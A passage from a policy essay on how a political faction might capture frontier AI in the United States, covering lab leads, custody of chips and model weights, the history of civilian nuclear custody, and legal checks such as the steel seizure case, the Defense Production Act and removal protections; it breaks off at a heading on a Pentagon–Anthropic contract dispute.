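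Capture of AI might be harder to reverse than Orbán's capture of Hungary's media. A few journalists with a website can start a news outlet, whereas a new frontier lab needs enormous amounts of compute. Orbán's media could persuade voters but couldn't stop them from voting, and he could still lose an election after more than seven years of KESMA. A faction with exclusive access to very capable AI might be able to spy on its opponents or disrupt their campaigns so that it never faced an election it could lose.

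### Whether the leading lab is enough

In the calculation at the start of this section, separate labs did worst against a faction that needed only one of them. A faction that needs the leading lab in particular has a 50% chance of capturing it even without any common pressure, compared with 30% for the national project. Adding more labs doesn't lower the 50% figure, but the other labs can make the captured lab less valuable by catching up before the faction has finished using it.

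The protection depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time the faction needs. Suppose a faction wants to use a captured model to break into government networks and place loyal systems in the armed forces, and that this takes a year. If the next lab is three months behind, somebody outside the faction has an equally good model to detect the plan with for its last nine months. If the next lab is two years behind, nobody outside the faction has such a model before the plan is complete. Opposition parties, journalists and foreign governments can also use models with published weights to detect the plan, but these models help less the further they trail the leader.

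Changes in which lab leads also make the faction's task harder. Suppose it has to capture a lab two years before it acts, and any of five labs is equally likely to be ahead when it does act. The chance that it captures its chosen lab and that this lab is ahead at that point is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, lower than the 30% for the single project. A faction that can capture a lab quickly, after seeing which one is ahead, avoids this problem. A sitting president might be able to do that, but a group of officers who needed years to place allies inside a company probably could not.

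At the end of 2026, capturing the leading American lab would probably not have been enough to take over the country, because several companies were training frontier AI, none had publicly shown a lead of years over all the others, and armies still depended mostly on people. Capture could still have done serious harm, for example by giving an intelligence agency a better tool for watching the president's critics. If AI speeds up AI research, though, a small lead might grow.

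Public comparisons may misrepresent the gap between labs, because they mostly cover released models. Suppose the leading lab finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in May, while a rival finishes an equally good one in July and releases it at once. The public sees a gap of two months, but a faction inside the leading lab would have had six months with a model that nobody else could match.

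The gap may be wider still for hacking and other dangerous capabilities that companies hold back. Two labs could sell equally good chatbots while one was far ahead at breaking into computers. The gap could also be smaller than it looks, since a lab that seems second-best in public may have an equally strong system it has not released. Government testers who examined every lab's unreleased models could measure the real gap, but a faction that read their results would know which lab to capture.

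## Who physically controls the chips and the model weights

A faction that knew which lab to capture would still need machines to run the lab's model on. Two of the biggest American labs own almost none of the machines they use, and rent them from companies that include their competitors. Private labs therefore don't all guard their own machines, as people often assume when they argue that a single project, with one set of buildings and guards, would be easier to capture.

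### What custody gives a faction

A faction that physically controls a data centre can run any model whose weights are stored there in usable form. It can also stop other people from using the machines, or interrupt a model's training.

Stopping others from using a site's chips is much easier than running a model on them. A few guards could force the operators to cut the power, and a company with no other site would then have to stop work. A company with enough chips elsewhere could resume an interrupted training run from a saved copy, since developers save copies regularly.

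A faction that seizes a data centre may still be unable to run the model. If the weights are encrypted and staff in another city hold the keys, soldiers at the site can't use the weights. The faction also needs engineers who understand the system, technicians to replace failed chips and an electricity company to keep supplying power. Any of them could refuse, even after the faction has taken the site.

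The faction might not have the only copy of the weights either. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on machines that the developers may not control. Those machines need the weights to run the models. If a faction seized Anthropic's largest site, Amazon's customers could keep using the released models. Holding the weights is therefore most valuable for a new, unreleased model, which may exist in only one or two places.

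Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, describe a site that a national project might build to keep foreign spies away from its weights. The site would have thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers with no outside connection, and few people could enter more than one part of it. Sella Nevo, who led a study of the problem at the research organisation RAND, told them that only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules, because most research doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights.

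If a faction already ran the project, the same walls would keep out most of the people who might notice.

### Who owns the machines

In 2019 the American government had custody of the leading AI supercomputer, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in its worldwide dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with more than 50 times Summit's performance and about $7 billion of hardware. A government that started a national project now would have to build, rent or take machines to get custody of anything comparable.

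Epoch AI measures computing power by the number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip, needed to provide it. The table combines the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership details from the explorer's documentation and from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

| Lab | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the machines, including deals made in 2026 |
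|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, with further contracts with Google and Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google, joined in 2026 by SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, with some rented from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

These estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind could have had anything from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Someone with a copy of a lab's weights might therefore find machines to run them on outside all five, which could help either a faction or the people resisting it.

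The five largest sites each have a different owner. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with enough power for 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. The next four were Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic (1,037 megawatts), Oracle's Abilene site for OpenAI (824), Meta's Prometheus (676) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Together, the five sites had about 28% of the capacity of the 99 on Epoch AI's list.

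The ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had put New Carlisle first earlier that month, and it warns that about one estimate in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4. The finding that no single owner has most of the large sites is much more certain.

Most of the sites are in the United States, however. Pilz and colleagues found that the country hosted about 75% of the computing power in their dataset in March 2025, while China hosted about 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total, but the researchers checked the national shares against other sources and think they are probably reliable. Most of the sites Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 were also American, including 15 in Texas.

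### Separate labs, shared landlords

According to the table, Google owns machines that one of its labs uses and has contracts to supply three of the other four labs. CoreWeave supplies three labs, and Amazon and Oracle each supply two. Google also rents some capacity from SpaceX. If a president persuaded Google's leaders to cut off their outside customers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would all lose computing power on the same day.

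None of them would lose everything. OpenAI would still have Microsoft and Oracle, for example. Anthropic would still have Amazon, though it depends heavily on that one company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by electrical power, at the end of 2025.

A lab can also add new computing providers. In April and May 2026 Anthropic signed large new deals with Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave and agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Colossus 1 provides about 300,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The trade publication Capacity also lists a $30 billion arrangement for Microsoft's cloud and a $50 billion commitment with the data-centre company Fluidstack. But replacing a provider in an emergency would be harder than adding one, because spare machines are scarce. Epoch AI reported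 in May that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30%.

Companies that rent out computing power have reasons to keep their customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had more computing power than his chatbot Grok could use, while Anthropic had too few machines for its users. Musk also wanted investors to value SpaceX as a cloud company rather than a rocket company, which would make it worth more. If he cut off Anthropic to please a president, he would lose its rent, and other customers would wonder whether he would cut them off too. He might still do it if the president offered him something worth more.

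Renting chips can make capture harder. If Anthropic's chief executive tried to use a new model against the government, Amazon could turn off the machines at New Carlisle. Musk, by contrast, controls the company that trains Grok and also owns the data centres. But a cloud provider can only stop misuse that it knows about, and it may see little more than how heavily its chips are being used.

Whose cooperation a faction needs therefore depends on what it wants to do. To shut down all five labs, it would need the seven main owners of their machines: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX and Meta. To use one lab's newest model, it might need only that lab's leaders and a machine owner that doesn't question how the lab uses its machines.

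Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American companies, so they could all come under the same pressure.

The labs also share chip suppliers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Google depends less on Nvidia than its competitors do. About three-quarters of its computing power comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, but it still needs another company to manufacture them.

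A supplier that stops deliveries doesn't disable the chips a lab already has, so the pressure works slowly, but it could still be severe. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. If a lab got no new chips for a year while competitors of the same size grew at that rate, it would end the year with a quarter of their computing power. Nvidia would also put its own revenue at risk, because four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

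Contracts and access lists would show how separate the labs are. The argument that several labs are harder to capture than one national project would be stronger if cloud companies' employees couldn't read the weights of the labs they host, if a lab could replace its largest cloud provider within weeks, and if some of these providers earned little from the government. It would be weaker if engineers at one cloud company could access the weights of three labs, or if a provider could end a contract overnight at an official's request.

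### What data centres abroad add

American soldiers and police cannot reach a data centre in another country unless the host government cooperates. If that data centre held a working copy of a frontier model, a faction in Washington could not easily get exclusive access to the model by force. Nick Bostrom's proposal to spread an AI company's machines across several countries relies on this.

But a faction could go through the company instead. Suppose an American lab keeps a copy of its newest model in a rented data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and the president persuades its chief executive to restrict the model to a dozen officials. The chief executive can tell the staff in Johor to delete their copy. It would survive only if the staff refused to delete it or the Malaysian government refused to let them, and whoever kept it would lack most of the people who knew how to improve it.

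Foreign sites are also small. In March 2025 the American machines in Pilz and colleagues' dataset had 17 times the computing power of those in the European Union. Even Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could deny chips to foreign projects that threatened its lead, so a government that defied Washington might have trouble replacing its machines.

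Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* calls for Europe to build much more computing power, and argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. This may be true of bargaining between governments. But foreign computing power would protect Americans from a faction at home only if some foreign government wanted to oppose the faction and had its own capable model to use against it.

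Keeping a copy of the model abroad also adds a possible captor, the host government, which could seize the machines for its own use or share the model with a faction it favors.

### A national project with several sites and several keys

A national project wouldn't have to put everything in one place, and might not be able to. The five labs used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A year later, the site with the most computing power, Colossus 2, had about 1.5 million. A project that took over all of the labs' work would therefore need many sites. If it only trained models and left companies to serve the public, it could use fewer, since roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to running models for users.

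Having several sites would protect the project from a local seizure, because a rogue commander who took one site would not control the others. It would offer less protection against a director who could send the same order to all of them. Each site would also need its own guards and perhaps its own copy of the weights. Forethought observes that some security risks grow with the number of people and buildings, so a large enough single project could be more exposed to theft than several smaller ones.

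Dividing control would do more to restrain the director. Suppose the Energy Department guarded the buildings, an independent commission held the keys to the weights and the director ran the research. The director could not open the newest model without the commission, and the commission could not run it without the Energy Department. There is some precedent for requiring two people to agree. Tschirhart and Stockton report that after Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency required two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data.

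The United States divided custody of its nuclear weapons after the Second World War. If a national AI project divided custody of its chips and model weights in a similar way, and this worked, the project could be harder to capture from inside than SpaceX, where one man controls the lab and its machines. But the president might appoint the director, the energy secretary and the commissioners who hold the keys, and could then try to bring the keys back under one person's control.

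### How civilians lost custody of the bomb

Congress feared that a military nuclear programme would bypass democracy and start a careless arms race. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore gave the production and possession of nuclear weapons to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over in 1947. The Act also let the president order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces "from time to time". *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts how presidents used that power.

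Custody of the bomb was separate from authority to use it. According to CrimeReads, the Act let the president transfer weapons but didn't specify who could authorise an attack. But because civilians held the bombs, the armed forces couldn't use one without first getting it from them.

The armed forces formally asked for custody in July 1948. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, they argued mainly that whoever would have to deliver the bomb should have it and be familiar with it, and that authority should lie with a single command. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the bomb was not simply another weapon. President Truman sided with Lilienthal, and in a public statement on 24 July he called custody of atomic weapons a proper function of the civil authorities (Truman Library, 1948).

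This arrangement lasted less than three more years. In June 1950 Truman gave the armed forces 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear material, for training. On 6 April 1951 he called in the commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean. According to a history from Y-12, a government weapons plant, Truman feared that Chinese and Soviet forces would drive the Americans out of Korea. He authorised the transfer of a small number of complete weapons, to be kept on Guam. Wellerstein says Truman had not consulted the commission first.

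President Eisenhower went much further. An official summary attached to a 1961 White House memo, *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, lists the steps. In June 1953 he gave the armed forces enough nuclear components to match the assemblies they already held. In 1955 he left the most powerful weapons sent to bases and ships under the commission's custody, but a year later the commission agreed to let military officers act as its custodians, so the military physically held weapons that were still officially in the commission's custody. In April 1956 Eisenhower also authorised the automatic transfer of the whole stockpile in an emergency.

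When Eisenhower took office in 1953, the United States had about 1,000 nuclear bombs, and the Atomic Energy Commission held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961, it had about 18,000, and the armed forces held 90% of them. The commission could have held more bombs in 1961 than in 1953. It lost control of most of the arsenal largely because the new weapons went to the armed forces.

Something similar could happen faster with AI. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If an independent commission guarded a national project's original sites but the Pentagon guarded the new ones, the commission could soon have custody of only a small share of the project's computing power, even if it kept every machine it started with.

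Wellerstein finds no single decision that ended civilian custody of nuclear weapons. He attributes the change partly to the Cold War, which made speed seem more important, and partly to later commissioners, who fought less hard than Lilienthal. Bomb design also mattered. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core that civilians could keep while soldiers kept the rest, but later designs sealed the core inside. He adds that engineers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the government's priority.

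Elected presidents made the transfers to prepare for war, under a power that Congress had given them, and the armed forces did not turn the bombs on the government, so the episode wasn't a capture. But it is good evidence that divided custody doesn't last when one person can waive it and has a reason to. Eisenhower also went beyond changing custody when, in 1957, he let some field commanders use nuclear weapons in certain situations without his explicit approval.

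A national AI project would face the same pressure. During a crisis with China, officials would complain that waiting for a second key slowed them down, and the president could agree to a small exception. The division would be more likely to last if only Congress could change it, the president couldn't dismiss the second key's holders, and the system wouldn't run without them. If a national project met those conditions while private labs let one executive open their newest models, the number of projects would matter less than who held the keys. A second key that the president could waive with a memo would offer little protection against the president, though it might still stop a general or a director.

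Control of model weights is harder to keep divided than control of bombs, because people can copy weights. When Truman sent bombs to Guam, the Atomic Energy Commission no longer had them and knew how many were gone. A commission guarding a model's weights would still have them after someone made a copy, and might not find out that the copy existed.

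## What the law can stop, for a company and for a government project

Courts act only when someone with the legal right to do so brings a case, and a private company has more such rights than a government official. A commission can't ask a judge to order the return of a copy of its model if it doesn't know someone has made one.

### Who can bring a case

To sue in a federal court, a person or organisation needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. If officials seized an AI company's data centre, the company could easily show this. It could argue that they had taken its property without authority, or without due process (a fair chance to contest the decision). If officials ordered the company to change how its model answers questions, it would know about the order and could also claim a violation of its freedom of speech.

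The head of safety at a national project would own neither the machines nor the model. If the director fired her for refusing to remove a restriction that stops the model from tracking the president's critics, she might sue over her job but would struggle to get a court to restore the restriction. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court left most decisions about security clearances to the executive, so the director could also remove her by withdrawing her clearance. An agency that objected would usually need to be represented by the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

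Secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law, and the Supreme Court ruled that they had no standing to sue because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages. In 1974 it had ruled that a taxpayer had no standing to make the government publish what the CIA spends. Individual members of Congress also usually can't sue when they think a president has bypassed them.

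These difficulties also arise with a private lab if its leaders don't want to sue. If a chief executive quietly gives officials special access to a model, the people those officials use it against will have as much trouble finding out as they would with a national project. A company's legal rights help against a faction that coerces it, but hardly at all against one it cooperates with.

### The steel seizure

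The best-known case of a company's rights stopping a president began in 1951, during the Korean War, when American steel companies and their workers couldn't agree on wages in new contracts. The union called a national strike for just after midnight on 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep managing the mills for the government. They obeyed under protest, and the companies sued.

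The courts moved quickly. On 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 and 13 May, and ruled against Truman six to three on 2 June. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is still the leading case on what a president may do without Congress. Despite the courts' speed, the government had held the mills for 55 days, including 33 after the district judge's order.

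Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from a statute or from the Constitution. No statute authorized Truman's seizure, and Black rejected the argument that Truman could take over factories at home because he commanded the armed forces.

Lawyers now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

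- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its weakest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such emergencies and Truman had not used them.

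A president who seized an AI lab without a statute would probably claim to be acting in the "zone of twilight", since Congress has never voted on whether a president may do that. The lab would reply that Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property for defence and then let it expire, which suggests Congress didn't want them to keep that power.

The ruling protects companies less than it may seem. At least five of the nine justices would have allowed the seizure or left room for stronger powers in a worse emergency. Justice Harold Burton, for example, voted against Truman but declined to say what a president could do if the country faced imminent invasion. A president might claim that a rival country's lead in AI was that kind of emergency.

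The ruling also restrains only the president. Black wrote that Congress "can authorize the taking of private property for public use". If a president's party controlled both houses and passed a law to seize the frontier labs, the seizure would fall into Jackson's first category, where courts would resolve almost every doubt in its favour. An older statute might even be enough. Justice Tom Clark pointed out that a 1948 law let the president take immediate possession of a plant whose owner failed to fill an order for goods the armed forces needed. A version of that law is still in force, though it isn't clear whether it covers a data centre running an AI model.

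### Seizures that outran the lawsuits

Truman's lawyers could cite plenty of precedents. The government seized companies during labour disputes more than four dozen times in the Second World War (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*). The most controversial seizures were of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer with about 600 shops. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, had refused to renew a union contract at its Chicago warehouse.

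On 25 April 1944 President Roosevelt ordered the secretary of commerce to take over the company's Chicago properties. Two days later soldiers carried Avery out of the building. The government asked a court to stop the company from interfering, but the case ended without a ruling when officials returned the properties. They did so on 9 May, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018).

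Politics probably did more than the law to end this first seizure. In a Gallup poll, about 60% of Americans said it was a mistake, the House set up a committee to investigate, and Roosevelt faced an election that year. The seizure also wasn't working well, because Avery could still run most of the business by telephone.

After another strike, the government seized Montgomery Ward properties in nine cities on 27 December 1944. It again went to court, suing the company and sixteen of its officers to establish that the seizure was lawful. The district court ruled against the government but suspended its judgment until the appeal was over, so the government kept the properties (*United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, Seventh Circuit, 1945).

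The appeal depended on the meaning of "production." Congress had let the president seize facilities equipped for the production of things useful in the war, and Montgomery Ward said that it mostly sold goods rather than producing them. Two of the three appeal judges sided with the government, using another statute's definition of production, which included handling and transporting goods. If courts read a modern emergency law as broadly, an AI company might not be protected just because Congress wrote the law with factories in mind.

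The company then turned to the Supreme Court. Officials returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on 18 October 1945, the day before the government filed its response. On 5 November the Court set the appeal judgment aside and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide (*Montgomery Ward & Co. v. United States*, 1945). The government had held the properties for almost ten months, and no binding ruling ever settled whether it had the right to do so.

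A faction that seized an AI lab could copy the weights on the first day, and a judge who later ordered the faction to return the buildings couldn't be sure it had deleted every copy. A lawsuit would protect a lab well only if a judge blocked the seizure within days and no higher court suspended the order.

### What the Defense Production Act lets officials demand

A president who wanted an AI company's help might be able to get it through the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, without seizing anything. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written after the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, examines how it might apply to AI.

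The least controversial power lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. If the Pentagon and a bank both want to use a model when the developer is short of chips, officials can make the developer serve the Pentagon first. The powers to impose contracts and allocate resources go further, and the president can attach any conditions to an allocation that seem necessary for defence. The government used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that it had barely used the power since.

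Lawyers disagree about whether the Act can make a company supply something it doesn't already sell. Some agencies think it can. Baker replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had intended to give that power, and a Commerce Department regulation normally lets companies reject priority orders for items they don't supply. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague laws.

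A lot then depends on what counts as the same product. Suppose a company's contract bars customers from using its model for mass surveillance, and the government demands the model without that term. Officials would say they want the same weights on different terms, while the company would say the restriction is part of the service and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks neither side would be sure to win, though the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

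If officials demanded that the company retrain the model to remove its safety restrictions, the company would have a better case, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could respond that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The nearest precedent comes from the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, but the FBI was relying on an older and much vaguer law. The company could also argue that forced retraining would make it express values it rejects, but courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

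The director of a national project would avoid all these arguments. The project's staff would already work for the government, so the director could order them to retrain the model that afternoon.

A company that disobeyed an order under the Act would risk criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects it to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary block, which a judge can grant within days. He adds that officials may not need to win in court if the threat alone changes what the company does. Legal uncertainty therefore partly helps the government, because a company with a 60% chance of winning might still settle rather than risk its contracts and its executives' freedom.

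The Act doesn't let the president confiscate a company. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Spencer Ackerman's plan to use the Act to seize the AI companies would therefore need a new statute. Hastings-Woodhouse describes another route, in which the government could reserve so much compute that nobody else can train a frontier model. This relies on the Act's allocation power, which still exists. The cloud companies that own the machines and the labs that rent them could both challenge such a reservation.

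Congress can also let the Defense Production Act expire by not renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the expiry date as 30 September 2026. A stopgap law that funded the government until 11 December also extended the Act's expiring powers (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). On 30 November, Congress still hadn't agreed on what would follow the stopgap (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

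The Defense Production Act's expiry date is a check on the president, who can veto a repeal but can't veto Congress's failure to renew it. When the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, agencies could not award new priority contracts, though Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* notes that they could arguably still place orders under old ones. But Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, and most lapses have been unintended results of budget timing rather than attempts to restrain a president.

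### What compensation prevents

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. That requirement would block Ackerman's proposal to pay the owners of AI companies nothing. In the steel case, Justice William Douglas wrote that even a seizure lasting a week requires payment. He concluded that because only Congress can raise money, only Congress can authorise a seizure that the government will have to pay for.

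An AI company's high price might not protect it, because a faction wouldn't have to buy the whole company. Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, roughly a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. But if a faction took over one data centre for 40 days, the government might owe only something like a fair rent. A standing federal fund now pays most court judgments against the government without a new vote in Congress, and a court might award the money years later, long after the faction had finished with the model.

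Compensation doesn't restore the owners' control, and the money would come from taxpayers rather than from the faction. Paying owners could also make a takeover easier, because a board that would fight confiscation might accept a full price. Many kinds of pressure wouldn't count as a taking. For example, if officials declined to renew a company's contract unless it changed its model, they wouldn't have taken any property.

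The steel companies got an injunction partly because money was a poor remedy. The government had argued that they could claim compensation later if the seizure was unlawful. Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and that much of the damage to a working business would be hard to measure. A lab could make the second argument more strongly, since nobody knows what it costs a company to lose sole possession of its newest model.

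### Who can dismiss the people holding the keys

A national project has no owners to sue on its behalf, so people who want to protect it usually propose an independent board or commission with the power to refuse. This protection depends on the president being unable to dismiss the members, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to prevent such dismissals.

The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. President Trump removed her anyway, and his administration argued that limits like this were unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that a district court ordered her reinstatement, the Supreme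 Court suspended that order, and on 29 June it ruled for Trump, six to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the Federal Trade Commission's members from such dismissal for 90 years. Similar protections at dozens of other agencies now probably have little legal force.

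The Court ruled the same day against Trump's removal of a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI commission would have no comparable history.

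The argument that an AI commission would differ from the Federal Trade Commission looks weak. It relies on the Court having described executive power mainly as enforcing Congress's instructions against private parties, which a commission that only guarded the keys to the government's own model wouldn't do. But controlling a powerful military tool seems even more central to a president's job than suing companies for misleading advertising. Congress couldn't easily keep the keys itself either, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

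The Court left open whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials, such as a security chief whom the project's director appoints. This may not matter much, because a president could dismiss the director and choose a replacement who would dismiss the security chief.

The law clearly protects private labs better than a government project from a president who wants to remove key people. A president has no legal power to remove Anthropic's trustees, Google's board or the engineers who manage access to a model. Dismissed officials can challenge their removal in court, as members of at least eight agencies did after Trump removed them, but they will now usually lose if their only argument is that the president had no good reason to remove them.

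Congress could still design a commission that is hard to bypass. The Congressional Research Service suggests minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes, and notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules like these. Suppose a statute requires four votes from a five-member commission to unlock a new model, even when seats are vacant. If a president dismisses the two members who object, the other three can't unlock anything until the Senate confirms replacements.

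Such a rule would protect the project only if the software enforced it and the president couldn't install temporary members. It would also fail if a Senate majority supported the faction. And a president might argue that no statute can lock the commander-in-chief out of a weapon in wartime. That claim would fall in Jackson's weakest category, but a court might not have time to decide it.

### Money and oversight

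Congress can stop paying for a national project, a power it lacks over a private lab. It can also attach conditions to the money. The September 2026 stopgap law, for example, barred the White House budget office from giving political appointees more influence over some grants until 11 December, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Congress could forbid a national project to spend anything on a model that outside auditors hadn't examined.

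Congress would find it harder to use its power over funding against a project that a faction had already captured. It now funds much of the government through stopgap laws that continue existing spending, so the project would keep its money unless legislators agreed to single it out. If they held up the whole bill instead, other agencies would close too, in what Trapnell says would be the third funding lapse of 2026. To cut off the money in the middle of a budget period, Congress would need to pass a new law, with the support of two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoed it. A project that had already built its data centres might also do a lot of harm with only a few months of money for salaries and electricity.

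Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony, but a president can tell officials not to cooperate, and the courts are slow to settle these disputes. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. A private company's chief executive would find it harder to delay that long, since a company can't claim the president's right to keep advice confidential. So although Congress has more financial power over a national project, it may find it easier to get information from a private lab.

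### What Delaware, California and Brussels can do

Private labs also answer to state and foreign governments, which no president appoints. Delaware matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic because both are incorporated there. The state's business court can decide who lawfully holds a board seat, which would help if a faction tried to replace directors with an improper vote. Its attorney general can hold a charity to its purpose, and a charity controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California used this power to get commitments that the charity would keep choosing the company's directors and that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. Delaware has no such role at SpaceX, which moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

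California regulates the labs more directly. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of catastrophic risks they find in models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who report such risks. These rules could expose a chief executive's misuse of an unreleased model, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a company worth $2 trillion.

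Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can impose much larger fines on developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents from these developers, test their models and order them to restrict or withdraw the models in Europe. But the Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its rules for models apply to those on the European market. A faction that kept a model inside an American intelligence agency would be largely beyond the Act's reach.

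None of these governments could stop a lawful federal seizure. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and a state can't regulate federal operations without federal consent. The Commission has no authority over a building in Texas. If federal officers seized a lab's machines under a valid order, a Delaware judge could still rule on who sat on the company's board, but the board would no longer control the machines.

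A state might sue in federal court over an unlawful seizure if it could show an injury of its own, such as lost tax revenue. Such a suit would matter most if the company's leaders had decided not to fight, because California's attorney general wouldn't need their permission. But the state would have to know about the seizure and win on the same grounds as the steel companies did in 1952. European officials could threaten to exclude the seized company's products from their market. That would worry a president who wanted the model for political surveillance at home less than one who cared about the company's revenue.

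State and European powers therefore protect the public mainly against a company's own leaders. They would add very little protection under a national project, because California's safety law couldn't bind a federal agency and the European rules wouldn't apply to a model that the project never offered in Europe.

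## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No president has yet seized an AI lab, so AI has no exact match for the steel companies' fight with President Truman. The nearest recent case is a contract dispute that began in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its Claude models without two restrictions. The department then excluded Anthropic from its work, and the two sides spent the rest of the year in court.

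### A contract with two limits

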